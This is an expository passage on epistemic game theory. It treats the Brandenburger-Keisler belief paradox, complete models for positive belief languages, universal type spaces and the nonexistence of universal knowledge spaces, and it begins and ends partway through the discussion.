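Holliday and Pacuit (2016) argue in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions* that the verbal puzzle is also about one agent and doesn't need the notion of an assumption. Any description that picks out a single statement, such as "the strangest thing Bob believes", is enough. Let F be the statement "Ann believes that the strangest thing Bob believes is false", and suppose Ann believes that the strangest thing Bob believes is F. Then F is true if and only if Ann believes that F is false.

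- If F is true, Ann believes that F is false. F is about her own beliefs, and if she is right about those, F is false.
- If F is false, and Ann knows her own beliefs, she believes that F is false. But this makes F true.

Bob hardly matters in this version, since the description could just as well refer to one of Ann's own beliefs. Holliday and Pacuit therefore play down the second agent, whom Brandenburger and Keisler consider essential. They disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments start from different conditions. Holliday and Pacuit require Ann to have complete and correct beliefs about what she believes, so their argument can return to her beliefs without going through Bob. Brandenburger and Keisler's models contain no beliefs about oneself, so their argument needs Bob to return to Ann, but this also lets their theorem apply to agents who lack introspection.

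### The comparison with Moore's paradox

Yamada classifies both "Bob assumes D" and Moore's sentence ("It is raining but I don't believe it") as Moorean in a broad sense, although they are unbelievable for different reasons. Ann never believes "Bob assumes D", so it is equivalent to "Bob assumes D, and Ann does not believe that Bob assumes D", which has the form of Moore's sentence. But any statement that Ann can never believe can be rewritten in this form, so the form does not explain why she cannot believe this one. Yamada's explanation is a diagonal argument like Russell's.

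Another result Yamada proves makes the difference clearer. It concerns a single agent whose beliefs only have to be consistent, and a language with "and", "not" and "believes". The agent can believe any statement in this language that can be true, including Moore's sentence. If the statement is true in some state, we can add a new state where the agent considers only that old state possible, and so believes the statement. The statement remains true in the old state because the agent doesn't consider the new state possible in any of the old ones.

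The same method failed for "Bob assumes D" when we added the state a5 to the eight-state model. What Bob believes depends only on the states he considers possible, but what he assumes also depends on the states he rules out, so a new state can change what he assumes even if he rules that state out.

The ordinary logic of belief cannot express D either, because D refers back to the state in which we evaluate it. Brandenburger and Keisler's modal version adds D as a basic symbol and stipulates where it is true. In *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (2007), Pacuit first studied the puzzle in neighbourhood models, which list the sets of states an agent believes, but found hybrid logic more convenient. Hybrid logic names individual states, so it can express D as "Ann believes that Bob rules out this very state". Pacuit then derived the impossibility as a theorem of hybrid logic.

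### Is self-reference necessary?

In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo published a version of the liar paradox that seems to avoid self-reference. It is an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all later sentences are untrue. Suppose one of them is true. Then all the later ones are untrue. But the next sentence states only that those after it are untrue, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. Hence every sentence is untrue. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, so the first is true, which is again a contradiction.

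*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (Karimi, 2017) applies this idea to an infinite sequence of pairs of players, A₁ and B₁, A₂ and B₂, and so on. Each A believes that their partner B assumes that every later A believes their own partner's assumption is wrong. Karimi derives a contradiction by asking whether A₁ believes that B₁'s assumption is wrong.

The informal argument has a gap, because it moves from what A₁ believes about later players to what is true of them. Suppose every A is right about what their partner assumes but believes that this assumption is wrong. Then all the assumptions are correct and each A is mistaken about some later player, which is not a contradiction.

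Karimi's formal version avoids the gap by replacing the pairs with Ann and Bob at successive moments. At every moment, Ann believes that Bob assumes that D will be true at all later moments. Karimi's proof that this is impossible requires Ann, in each of her states, to consider every state of Bob possible. But the paper's definition of a model rules this out, so the theorem as stated applies to no model.

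The conclusion is still correct, and we can prove it from Abramsky and Zvesper's Basic Lemma without the extra condition. Suppose that Ann has this belief in state x at every moment. For each moment n, the lemma gives

D is false at x at moment n if and only if D is true at x at every later moment.

If D is false at moment n, it is true at every later moment, so it is true at n + 1 and at every moment after n + 1. But by the lemma, if D is true at every moment after n + 1, it is false at n + 1, which is a contradiction. So D is never false. But then it is true at every moment after the first, so by the lemma it is false at the first, which is again a contradiction.

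The assumption that Ann attributes to Bob at each moment concerns only later moments, so it never refers to itself. Philosophers disagree about whether Yablo's original list is free of circularity, and this version removes only one kind. D still contains a negation, and at every moment it depends on whether the states Ann considers possible for Bob lead back to her own.

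## Which belief languages have a complete model?

A complete model is easiest to get when the agents' language never mentions what they consider possible. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have infinitely many states, and that their language has at most countably many basic symbols, for facts such as who carries an umbrella. The language then has only countably many statements, so we can assign a possible statement about Bob to each of Ann's states, using every such statement at least once. In each state, Ann considers possible exactly those states of Bob where the assigned statement is true. Doing the same for Bob gives a complete model, as Brandenburger and Keisler point out.

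This works because we know where every statement is true before we choose what anyone considers possible, so filling one hole cannot create another. If the language describes beliefs, each choice can change where other statements are true, as happened when we added the state a5 to the eight-state model.

### The positive language

Brandenburger and Keisler also found a language that describes beliefs and still has complete models. Their *positive language* contains "and", "or", "for every", "for some", "believes" and "assumes", but not "not". Its basic statements cover which strategy an agent chooses, whether two states share a type, and which states an agent considers possible. Whatever Ann believes or assumes must be a statement about Bob's state alone, and vice versa. This language has a complete model for any finite or countable sets of strategies.

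The proof uses compact sets. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a compact set. If we remove 0, the set is no longer compact, because the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … converges to 0. Finite sets are always compact.

The types in the model are points of the Cantor space, the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Two sequences are close if they agree on a long initial stretch. For every non-empty compact metric space, there is a continuous map from the Cantor space that reaches every point. For example, we can map the Cantor space onto the numbers from 0 to 1 by reading each sequence as the binary digits after the point.

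With finitely many strategies, the construction has three steps:

1. Let each agent's types be the points of the Cantor space. A state combines a strategy with a type, so each agent's states form a compact space.
2. Collect all the non-empty compact sets of Bob's states. These sets are the points of another compact space, in which two sets are close if every member of each is near some member of the other.
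3. Choose a continuous map from Ann's types onto this new space. Each type considers possible exactly the states in the set that the map assigns to it. Do the same for Bob's types.

The map reaches every non-empty compact set of Bob's states, so for each such set, Ann has a type that assumes it. The construction is not circular because we fix the types before deciding what each one considers possible. It is also consistent with Cantor's theorem, because most sets of Bob's states are not compact, so the map does not need to reach them.

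It remains to show that every positive statement is true on a compact set of states. This holds for the basic statements, including "Ann considers y possible in x". Because the map is continuous, if Ann considers yₙ possible in xₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to y and x, then she considers y possible in x. Combining compact sets with "and", "or", "for every" or "for some" gives compact sets again. If a statement is true on a compact set of Bob's states, then the set of Ann's states in which she believes it is compact, and so is the set in which she assumes it. "Not" is the exception, since the complement of a compact set is usually not compact.

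A language can be very large and still have a complete model. Brandenburger and Keisler note that the model for the positive language stays complete if we add uncountably many basic relations, provided that each is compact. We can even add all the compact relations, so that every compact set of states has a statement that describes it.

### What the positive language cannot express

The positive language cannot express D, the statement that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong. The trivial statement and "Bob rules out nothing" are both positive, and so are the two statements about beliefs built from the latter. If D were equivalent to a positive statement, "Bob assumes D" would also be equivalent to one. A model that was complete for the positive language would then have no hole at any statement on the impossibility proof's list, which contradicts the theorem. The negation of D, however,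 is positive, because it is just the statement that Ann's state belongs to a mutual pair.

The table below sorts some other statements, assuming each agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella. The negative answers refer to the Cantor-space model.

| Statement | Expressible? | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing | Yes | Ann believes that Bob considers every state of hers possible |
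| Ann does not believe that Bob carries an umbrella | Yes | Ann considers possible a state in which Bob carries none |
| Ann considers it possible that Bob's assumption is right | Yes | Ann considers possible a state in which Bob considers her actual state possible |
| Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong | No | None |
| Ann does not assume that Bob carries an umbrella | No | None |
| Bob rules something out | No | None |

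Some negative facts can therefore still be expressed. Bob has only two options, so "Bob carries no umbrella" is a basic statement, and Ann does not believe that he carries one if she considers it possible that he carries none.

"Bob rules something out" is not expressible because the set of types for which it is true is not compact. There is a sequence of types in which Bob considers only finitely many of Ann's states possible, with these finite sets spread more and more densely over all of her states. Bob rules something out in each of these types, but a subsequence converges to a type in which he rules out nothing. The same argument applies to "Ann does not assume that Bob carries an umbrella", using finite sets of states in which he carries one.

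### Monotone operations

Abramsky and Zvesper also give a more general reason why leaving out "not" avoids the contradiction. An operation O on statements is *monotone* if O(p) implies O(q) whenever p implies q. Negation, the one operation on truth values without a fixpoint, is also the only one that is not monotone. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every monotone operation on a complete lattice has a fixpoint. The fixpoint lemma therefore gives no contradiction in a language whose operations are all monotone.

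Monotonicity is also useful for defining beliefs. *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2007) defines common belief in p as a fixpoint in which everyone believes both p and that p is common belief. The definition refers to itself, but it has a solution because the operation is monotone. The paper's language allows negation, as long as the variable standing for the fixpoint is always inside an even number of negations.

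Monotonicity does not fully explain why the positive language is safe, because "assumes" is not monotone: an agent does not assume the weaker statements that follow from its assumption. The rule that Ann can only assume statements about Bob's state is therefore essential. Without it, we could define D without using "not". Let q(x) again mean that x belongs to a mutual pair, and consider this statement about x:

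> For some state x′ of Ann, x′ assumes "Bob carries an umbrella", and x′ assumes "Bob carries an umbrella, or q(x)".

If q(x) is false, the two assumed statements are equivalent, and a complete model has a state x′ that assumes them. If q(x) is true, the second statement is trivial, and no state can assume both. The whole statement is therefore true exactly when q(x) is false, so it is equivalent to D.

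### Types as permitted sets

The Cantor-space model is an instance of a more general method. Abramsky and Zvesper start by choosing which sets of states the agents are permitted to assume. Write Sa and Sb for the agents' strategies, Ta and Tb for their types, and P(X) for the permitted subsets of X. The task is then to solve two equations together:

Ta ≅ P(Sb × Tb) and Tb ≅ P(Sa × Ta).

The symbol ≅ means that the two sides match one to one, so each permitted set of Bob's states is the assumption of exactly one type of Ann. If P permitted every subset, Cantor's theorem would rule out a solution.

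We can look for a solution in stages. If each agent has two strategies and we begin with one type for each, Bob has two states. These have three non-empty subsets, so Ann gets three types at the next stage, and so does Bob. Each agent then has six states, which gives each of them 63 types at the following stage and 2¹²⁶ − 1 at the one after. Each stage adds one more order of belief. After infinitely many stages, we take a limit and, if necessary, continue until another stage adds nothing new. The result is a terminal model, which computer scientists call a *final coalgebra*.

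Abramsky and Zvesper apply this method in three settings.

| Setting | Permitted sets | Infinite sequences of stages needed | Why "not" is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of bounded size | Sets below a fixed infinite size | More than one | The complement of a small set is too large |
| Stone spaces | Compact sets | One | The complement of a compact set is usually not compact |
| Algebraic lattices | Certain sets closed upwards, or certain sets closed downwards | One | The complement is closed in the opposite direction |

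In the first setting, the bound must be large enough that any set smaller than the bound also has fewer subsets than the bound. The simplest choice is to permit only finite sets, since a finite set has finitely many subsets. The set of all the model's states is always too large to be permitted, so no agent can be completely uncertain about the other, which means there is a hole at the trivial statement.

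Stone spaces are compact spaces, like the Cantor space, in which a yes-or-no question can separate any two points. In a model built on these spaces, an agent can be completely uncertain. The model is close to Brandenburger and Keisler's, except that no two types share the same assumption, as they may in theirs.

Algebraic lattices come from domain theory, the study in computer science of how finite pieces of information approximate infinite objects. In one version, a permitted set that contains a state must also contain every state above it in the order. If a statement is true at one state and false at a higher one, we therefore can't use it as an assumption until we enlarge the set of states where it is true. With this adjustment, all three settings support the positive connectives, along with "believes" and "assumes".

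Mariotti, Meier and Piccione (2005), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs for Compact Possibility Models*, had already constructed a universal type space for compact beliefs from belief hierarchies. In these hierarchies, the beliefs at every order are compact sets, and the agents have common knowledge that the beliefs are consistent across orders. Each such hierarchy corresponds to exactly one compact set of combinations of a state of the world and the other agents' types. *Hierarchies of ambiguous beliefs* describes a larger universal space that contains both this space and the standard space of probabilistic types. Each type in the larger space holds a compact set of probabilistic beliefs.

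### A language for rationality

Brandenburger and Keisler asked whether some logic has complete models for every game, can express rationality and belief in rationality, and can be used to derive well-known predictions about how people play.

For finite games, the positive language already does some of this. Suppose Ann wants to carry an umbrella exactly when Bob does, and call her choice rational unless the alternative would be better in every case she considers possible. "Ann is rational" then means that she either carries an umbrella and considers it possible that Bob does, or carries none and considers it possible that he carries none. This is a positive statement, and so are "Bob believes that Ann is rational" and the higher-order beliefs built from it. The same method works for any finite game if rationality depends only on Ann's strategy and which of Bob's strategies she considers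 possible, because we can list all the rational combinations.

Beliefs without probabilities are also enough to derive some predictions. *Hierarchies of Compact Beliefs and Rationalizable Behavior* (Mariotti, 2003) uses hierarchies of compact sets to justify rationalizable play, the play that common belief in rationality allows. *Possibilistic Beliefs and Higher-Level Rationality* (Chen, Micali and Pass, 2014) proves that the strategies consistent with *k* levels of rationality are exactly those that survive *k* rounds of an elimination procedure.

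Zvesper (2010), in *Playing with Information*, found a different language with complete models for every game. It keeps "not" and "believes" and allows infinitely long conjunctions, but has no "assumes". It can express both rationality and common belief in rationality. Each state in the model is a largest possible set of statements that can all be true together. To obtain a state of Bob that assumes a statement p about Ann, Zvesper takes a separate model for each statement compatible with p and places these models side by side. He then adds a new state of Bob that considers possible one state from each model, in which p and that model's statement are both true. As in Yamada's result for a single agent, adding this state does not change what is true in the old models, though it could if the language contained "assumes".

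If this language could also refer to the current state, it could express D, and no complete model would exist for any game in which Ann has a choice. Zvesper had conjectured that complete models would still exist. The previous section showed that if D is true in some state of Ann, the model has a hole at D or at "Bob believes D". So we only need to show that D is true in at least one of her states.

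Suppose that it is. Then every state of Ann belongs to a mutual pair, so whatever she believes that Bob believes about her is true. Let M be the statement "Ann carries an umbrella but does not believe that Bob believes she does".

- If M is true in some state, completeness gives Bob a state that believes M, and Ann a state that believes that Bob believes M. M must be true in that state of Ann. But there she also believes that Bob believes she carries an umbrella, so M is false.
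- If M is never true, then whenever Ann carries an umbrella, she believes that Bob believes it. By the same argument, whenever she carries none, she believes that Bob believes that. Completeness also gives her a state in which she considers all of Bob's states possible. So either Bob believes in every state that she carries an umbrella, or he believes in every state that she does not. But a complete model must contain a state in which he assumes each.

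Zvesper also conjectured that the language would still have complete models if we added "assumes" but not the ability to refer to the current state. This argument does not settle that conjecture.

Other predictions need more than plain possibility. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better. To justify eliminating such strategies round by round, a player has to treat some of the opponent's choices as extremely unlikely but still possible. Game theorists represent this attitude with *lexicographic* beliefs, ranked lists of probability distributions in which each one only breaks ties left by those before it. Keisler and Lee (2023) proved in *Common Assumption of Rationality* that every finite game has a complete structure of such beliefs in which both players can be rational, assume that the other is rational, and so on through every order. In any such structure,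 the strategies they can choose are exactly those that survive the elimination. Assumption here is a probabilistic notion related to Brandenburger and Keisler's, and it applies to sets of states rather than to statements in a language.

Keisler and Lee's structure depends on the game, and they leave open whether one structure could work for all games with the same strategies. Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, reach the same prediction in a terminal structure by replacing assumption with "cautious belief". Lee (2016), in *Admissibility and assumption*, keeps assumption and works with a single space of coherent lexicographic hierarchies, where common assumption of rationality is possible. But some hierarchies in that space do not belong to any type in any lexicographic type structure.

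## Can one model hold every possible hierarchy of beliefs?

We can ask for a single model that contains every belief hierarchy an agent could have, instead of fixing a language. Such a model exists if beliefs are ordinary probabilities, with one qualification about which hierarchies count. If agents simply know things or don't, no model is large enough to contain every hierarchy.

### Building the universal type space

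The best-known construction is in Mertens and Zamir's *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* (1985), which assumes that the set of possible worlds is compact. Siniscalchi presents a later version by Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel that requires only that the set be a *Polish* space. Roughly, a Polish space has distances, no missing limit points, and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Finite sets and the real line are Polish. If X is Polish, so is Δ(X), the set of probability distributions over X, so the property carries over from each order of belief to the next.

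For two agents who are uncertain about the same set of worlds S, the construction has four steps.

1. Take the spaces Xₖ from the original definition of a hierarchy, starting with X₀ = S. Ann's hierarchy is a list (μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …), where μₖ is a distribution over Xₖ₋₁. Let H be the set of all such lists.
2. Keep only the coherent lists, in which each μₖ₊₁ agrees with μₖ about everything that μₖ covers.
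3. Take the limit. Each μₖ covers only finitely many orders of Bob's beliefs, but Kolmogorov's extension theorem combines them all. By the same theorem, the probabilities for the first *n* tosses of a coin, for every *n*, determine the probability of any event in the infinite series. Each coherent list therefore corresponds to exactly one distribution over S × H, and every such distribution comes from a coherent list.
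4. Remove doubts about coherence. A coherent Ann may still think that Bob's beliefs are incoherent. We remove every list that is not certain that Bob's list is coherent, then every list that is not certain that Bob's list survived this removal, and so on. Let T* be the set of lists that survive every round.

The result is an identity:

T* ≅ Δ(S × T*).

The types in T* correspond one-to-one with the distributions over the world and the other agent's types, so the space is complete. It is also terminal, because for any other type space, exactly one map into T* preserves all the beliefs. That map sends each type to its own hierarchy. In the weather example, it sends the duplicate types b2 and b3 to the same point.

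Cantor's theorem rules out a one-to-one match between a set and all its subsets, but S × T* has fewer distributions than subsets. On a Polish space, the probabilities of countably many events determine a distribution. So there are no more distributions over S × T* than real numbers, and T* already has as many members as there are real numbers if S has at least two worlds.

A modeller rarely has to work with T* itself. Mertens and Zamir also proved that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind.

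### Coherent beliefs that belong to no type

Probability theory needs only a set of worlds and a collection of events that have probabilities, without any distances or limits between worlds. Step 3 can fail in this more general setting. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, constructed a coherent hierarchy that no type in any type space can have.

Their example starts with a sequence of sets A₀, A₁, A₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1, which Andersen and Jessen had used in 1948. Each set contains the next, and no number belongs to all of them. Yet each set is so spread out that we can draw a number from it uniformly, as if from the whole interval. This would be impossible if every set had a well-defined length, so at least some of them do not.

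A world in the example is an infinite list of numbers, whose first entry comes from A₀, its second from A₁, and so on. Ann thinks that the actual world is some list s₀, that Bob is certain it is s₁, that Bob is certain that Ann is certain it is s₂, and so on. She doesn't know the lists, but she believes that each one is the previous list moved one place to the right, with a new number in front:

s₀ = (r, r′, r″, …)

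s₁ = (q, r, r′, …)

s₂ = (p, q, r, …)

Ann treats the different numbers as independent uniform draws. The number r is the first entry of s₀, the second entry of s₁ and the third entry of s₂, so it must belong to A₀, A₁ and A₂. We can meet this requirement for any finite number of lists by drawing r from the smallest of the sets involved. She therefore has a belief of every order, and all these beliefs agree with each other. But a type must have a single distribution over all the lists, which would require r to belong to every one of the A's, and no number belongs to all of them.

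An applied model is unlikely to involve sets like these, but the example matters because it shows that an agent can have coherent beliefs of every finite order without having one overall belief from which they all come. In Mertens and Zamir's construction, coherent beliefs of every finite order always come from one overall belief.

### Collecting types instead of hierarchies

A universal type space still exists without topology. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, built one by starting from types that already have an overall belief. They described every type in every type space over S by the statements true of it, such as "Ann gives probability at least 0.8 to rain". The statements may also concern beliefs about beliefs, to any finite order. There are too many type spaces to form a set, but all the descriptions draw on the same fixed set of statements, so the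 descriptions form a set, which is the new T*.

Each description also needs a distribution over worlds and descriptions of the other agent's types. To find it, we choose any type that fits the description, take its distribution, and replace each of the other agent's types with that type's description. The result is a probability distribution because the original was one. It is the same whichever type we choose, because the description fixes the probability of every statement, and these probabilities determine those of all other events in T*.

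Heifetz and Samet's 1999 paper constructs the same space by elimination. It starts with all the coherent hierarchies and deletes those that have no overall distribution. It then deletes any hierarchy that does not assign probability 1 to the other agent's hierarchy being among those that remain, and repeats this step until there are none left to delete, which may take infinitely many rounds. The remaining hierarchies are exactly the ones that belong to types.

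The 1998 proof showed that the new space is terminal but left open whether it is complete. Guarino credits Martin Meier with settling this in 2012, using a logic with infinitely long statements. Guarino's construction gives both properties at once and extends them to agents who have a separate belief for each event they might learn.

### Why the impossibility theorem still applies

The identity T* ≅ Δ(S × T*) does not conflict with Brandenburger and Keisler's result, although it seems to give Ann and Bob everything the result proves they cannot have. We can see why by repeating the diagonal argument inside a complete type structure. The derivation below, which is not from their paper, assumes that the types form Polish spaces and that there are at least two worlds, rain and dry.

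To define a counterpart of "assumes" for probabilities, we use the *support* of a belief, which is the smallest closed set to which the belief gives probability 1. A set is closed if it contains the limits of all its converging sequences. The support always exists, but there is usually no smallest set with probability 1 if we also allow sets that aren't closed. For example, if Bob's belief is spread evenly over a continuum of Ann's types, we can remove any single type from a set without changing the set's probability. We say that a type considers possible the other agent's types in the support of its belief about them, and that it assumes a set if that set is the support.

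Completeness then has two useful consequences:

- Every non-empty closed set of Ann's types is the support for some type of Bob. We choose a sequence of members that comes arbitrarily close to every member of the set, and give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Some type of Bob has this belief.
- For every type of Bob, Ann has a type that is certain Bob is of that type.

Let D be the set of Ann's types for which the diagonal formula is true. These are the types x such that every type of Bob that x considers possible rules out x. D has at least one member. Take any type x′ of Ann and a type y of Bob that is certain of x′. Ann has a type that is certain of y and rain, and another that is certain of y and dry weather. At least one of them is not x′. That type considers only y possible, and y rules it out because y is certain of x′, so it belongs to D.

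Suppose that D is closed. Then Bob has a type y₀ whose support is D, and Ann has a type that is certain of y₀. That type believes that Bob assumes D. But by the impossibility proof, Ann can never believe this, so D is not closed. Every support is closed, so no distribution has D as its support. No type of Bob therefore assumes D, and the structure has a hole at D even though it is complete in the sense that every distribution belongs to some type.

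Bob can still be certain of D, in the sense of giving it probability 1, if he spreads his belief over a sequence of types in D that comes arbitrarily close to every type in D. His support then also includes the limits of those types, and D is false at some of these limits.

### Knowledge has no highest order

Economists often represent knowledge without probabilities, using a model that Robert Aumann made standard in the 1970s. A *knowledge space* is a set of states, each of which specifies some basic fact, such as how a coin landed. Each player has their own division of the states into cells. In any state, a player considers all the states in the same cell possible, and no others, and knows whatever is true in all of them. The actual state is always in that cell, so everything a player knows is true.

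Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, proved that no universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two players and two basic facts. The *rank* of a space measures how complicated its players' knowledge is. To find it, we first separate the space's states by the basic facts alone, then separate them further by who knows those facts, then by who knows that, and so on. The rank is the point at which another round separates no more states. Ronald Fagin had independently proved in 1994 that spaces of every rank exist, but he did not construct them.

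This may take infinitely many rounds, so Heifetz and Samet count them with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers with ω, the first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, …, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A map that preserves everyone's knowledge also preserves the distinctions made in each round, so it can map a space only into spaces of equal or higher rank.

To construct a space of any desired rank, Heifetz and Samet imagine two players who cannot stay away from alcohol. Each has a record that lists, for every position up to some ordinal, whether the player is sober or drunk there. Players always know their own records, and being sober provides one further piece of knowledge:

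| Position | What a player who is sober there knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | How the coin landed |
| 1 | Whether the other player is sober at 0 |
| 2 | Whether the other player is sober at 1 |
| ω | Whether the other player's final decline began at an even or odd position |
| ω + 1 | Whether the other player is sober at ω |

The row for ω relies on a rule that, before ω, each player reaches a position *m* from which they are drunk at every later finite position. Suppose Ann is drunk at all finite positions. She can't tell whether Bob is sober at any of them, so his *m* could be any finite number. If she is also drunk at ω, she knows nothing more. If she is sober at ω, she knows whether *m* is even or odd, but still can't tell whether Bob is sober at any particular finite position. Every finite order of knowledge is the same in these two cases, so only a further round can distinguish them.

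Probabilities leave no such gap. Let Eₙ be the statement "*m* is odd and no greater than *n*". These statements become less informative as *n* grows, and together they cover every case in which *m* is odd. With ordinary probabilities, Ann's probability for Eₙ must approach her probability for "*m* is odd", so her beliefs about the statements Eₙ determine her probability that *m* is odd. With knowledge, she can know that *m* is odd without knowing any Eₙ. Heifetz and Samet attribute the whole difference between the two kinds of model to the fact that knowledge lacks this continuity.

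The same device works at every later ordinal that, like ω, has no immediate predecessor, so for each ordinal there is a knowledge space with exactly that rank. A universal space would be a set with some rank, but there would always be a space of higher rank that does not map into it. The best available substitute is a sequence of larger and larger models. *Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a canonical space for each ordinal, by analogy with Mertens and Zamir's hierarchies.

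### Arbitrary possibility relations

Knowledge spaces are quite restrictive, since their players are never wrong and always know what they know. In *On the nonexistence of universal information structures* (2005), Meier extended the nonexistence result to more general models without these conditions. In *Of what one cannot speak, must one pass over in silence?*, Roy and Pacuit state his theorem for models in which an agent may consider any set of states possible, even one that leaves out the actual state. They also argue that universality should be judged relative to a language.

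If the map into the universal model must be unique, Cantor's theorem quickly shows that no such model exists. Suppose U were one. For every non-empty set Y of its states, add a new state in which Ann considers exactly the states in Y possible. The enlarged model must map into U. This map must send each old state to itself, because the identity is the only belief-preserving map from U to itself. It must then send the new state for Y to a state of U in which Ann considers exactly the states in Y possible. Different sets need different states, so U would have at least as many states as it has non-empty sets of states. By Cantor's theorem, this is impossible for any model with more than one state, and a model with only one state could not represent both outcomes of a coin toss.

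This shortcut fails for knowledge spaces because a player must always consider the actual state possible. We therefore cannot assign an arbitrary set Y to a new state, and adding the state to a cell changes what the player knows in the cell's other states. This is why Heifetz and Samet needed the longer construction. However, the earlier construction with compact beliefs shows that a universal model can exist if we limit which sets agents may consider possible.

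### Probabilities without continuity

The universal type spaces above all require *countable* additivity, which means that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some theories of rational belief require this only for finitely many events. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, points out that Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for decision theory, lead to probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. An agent with such probabilities can believe in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which every ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win.

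These beliefs can have the same gap as knowledge. If Ann treats Bob's position *m* as the result of such a lottery, she gives probability 0 to every statement of the form "*m* is no greater than *n*". She can still give "*m* is odd" any probability. Meier cites Heifetz's earlier result that some coherent hierarchies covering every finite order have at least two finitely additive extensions to order ω.

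Whether a universal space exists then depends on which sets of states count as events, meaning the sets to which agents assign probabilities. Meier measures this with an infinite cardinal κ, and requires that any combination of fewer than κ events with "and" is also an event. With the smallest infinite cardinal, this covers only finite combinations. The next cardinal also allows countably infinite ones, as in standard probability theory. (Meier considers only *regular* cardinals, but this leaves out nothing, since the requirement for any other cardinal is equivalent to that for the next larger one.)

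For each such κ, Meier proved that a universal type space exists. He collected descriptions of types, as in Heifetz and Samet's topology-free construction, but allowed statements of any length below κ. If instead every subset of the states counts as an event, no universal type space exists for two or more players and two or more basic facts. Meier proved this with a probabilistic version of the story about the drunken players. The result holds even if the maps into the universal space need not be unique.

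In Meier's account, for every κ, two types can agree on all statements shorter than κ and differ on a longer one. So no κ is large enough to describe types fully, and no κ has a universal space that also serves for all larger cardinals.

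## How does the choice of language decide whether a universal model exists?

The previous section's non-existence results hold when maps between models must preserve everything the agents know or believe. Roy and Pacuit argue that this standard is too strict, because it covers agents' beliefs about sets of states that no sentence describes. If the maps only have to preserve what we can say in a chosen language, universal models exist for knowledge too.

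Roy and Pacuit want a universal model because smaller models, like the weather table in the first section, include assumptions about what the agents know about each other. Without one, we can always find another assumption to remove, so no model is neutral about what the agents believe.

### Maps that preserve sentences

Roy and Pacuit's language has basic facts, "not", "and", "Ann believes", and an operator for common knowledge. Every sentence is finite. A map from one model to another preserves the language if it sends each state to a state where the same sentences are true.

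Such a map can merge states that differ. Suppose that it is raining and Ann doesn't know when it will stop. The basic facts are "it rains on day 1", "it rains on day 2" and so on. Compare two states with the same actual weather:

- In x, Ann considers it possible that the rain will last any finite number of days, but rules out that it will last forever.
- In x′, she also considers it possible that the rain will never stop.

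No sentence in the language distinguishes x from x′, because each sentence is finite and mentions only finitely many days, and up to any given day, endless rain is the same as rain that stops later. A language with infinitely long sentences can distinguish the two states, because it includes "it rains on day 1, and on day 2, and so on", which Ann considers possible only in x′.

Roy and Pacuit use a standard construction from modal logic, the *canonical model*, to find a universal model for their language. Its states are the maximal consistent sets of sentences. Such a set contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation, and no contradiction follows from the set under the logic's axioms. In state Γ, Ann considers state Δ possible if Δ contains every sentence φ for which Γ contains "Ann believes φ". We can map any other model into the canonical one by sending each of its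 states to the set of sentences true there.

This works for a language without the common-knowledge operator, because the sentences true at each state of the canonical model are exactly the sentences that state contains. With the operator, this is no longer so, and the argument has to be changed. A statement p is common knowledge in Roy and Pacuit's sense if p is true, everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on. If we add "p is not common knowledge" to this infinite list of sentences, they cannot all be true, but any finite number of them can. Since a proof uses only finitely many premises, no contradiction can be derived from the list using the axioms, so some states of the canonical model contain all of it. At such a state, p is common knowledge, even though the state contains the sentence "p is not common knowledge".

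These spurious states also change what agents believe at other states. Suppose that the states Ann considers possible at w are v₁, v₂, v₃, …, and that at vₙ everyone's belief in p holds up to order n but fails at the next order. At w, Ann then believes that p is not common knowledge. But at the corresponding state in the canonical model, Ann also considers possible a spurious state where p is common knowledge. She therefore lacks that belief there, so the map does not preserve the language.

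We can repair the argument by using only *satisfiable* sets, whose sentences are all true together at some state of some model. For each maximal satisfiable set, we choose one model with such a state. We then combine the chosen models into a single model, in which agents in one part never consider states of another part possible. The truth of a sentence at a state depends only on the states reachable from it through chains of possibilities, so combining the models doesn't change which sentences are true at each state. Every state of every other model therefore has a counterpart in the combined model where the same sentences are true.

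The same construction works for knowledge spaces, since placing several side by side gives another knowledge space. It also works for languages with infinitely long sentences if we limit their length, because without a limit there are too many sentences to form a set. It fails if the language contains "assumes", since adding states can change what an agent assumes. Universal models of this kind are therefore compatible with Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem.

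### From possible worlds to types

Logicians usually represent probabilistic beliefs with a *probability frame*, which consists of a set of worlds and, for each agent at each world, a probability distribution over that set. Economists usually use type spaces. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2017) explain how to translate between the two in *From Type Spaces to Probability Frames and Back, via Language*.

It is easy to turn a type space into a frame, since we can take each combination of a state of the world and a type for every agent as one world. The reverse is harder because a frame does not distinguish the weather from Ann's beliefs about it. Its worlds are only labels connected by probabilities. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore add a language, with a list of basic facts and sentences of the form "Ann gives φ a probability of at least θ". The translation then has four steps:

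1. Collect all the sentences that are true at each world.
2. Separate the sentences about basic facts from those about Ann's beliefs and those about Bob's.
3. Use each resulting set of facts as a state of the type space, and each set of sentences about an agent's beliefs as a type of that agent.
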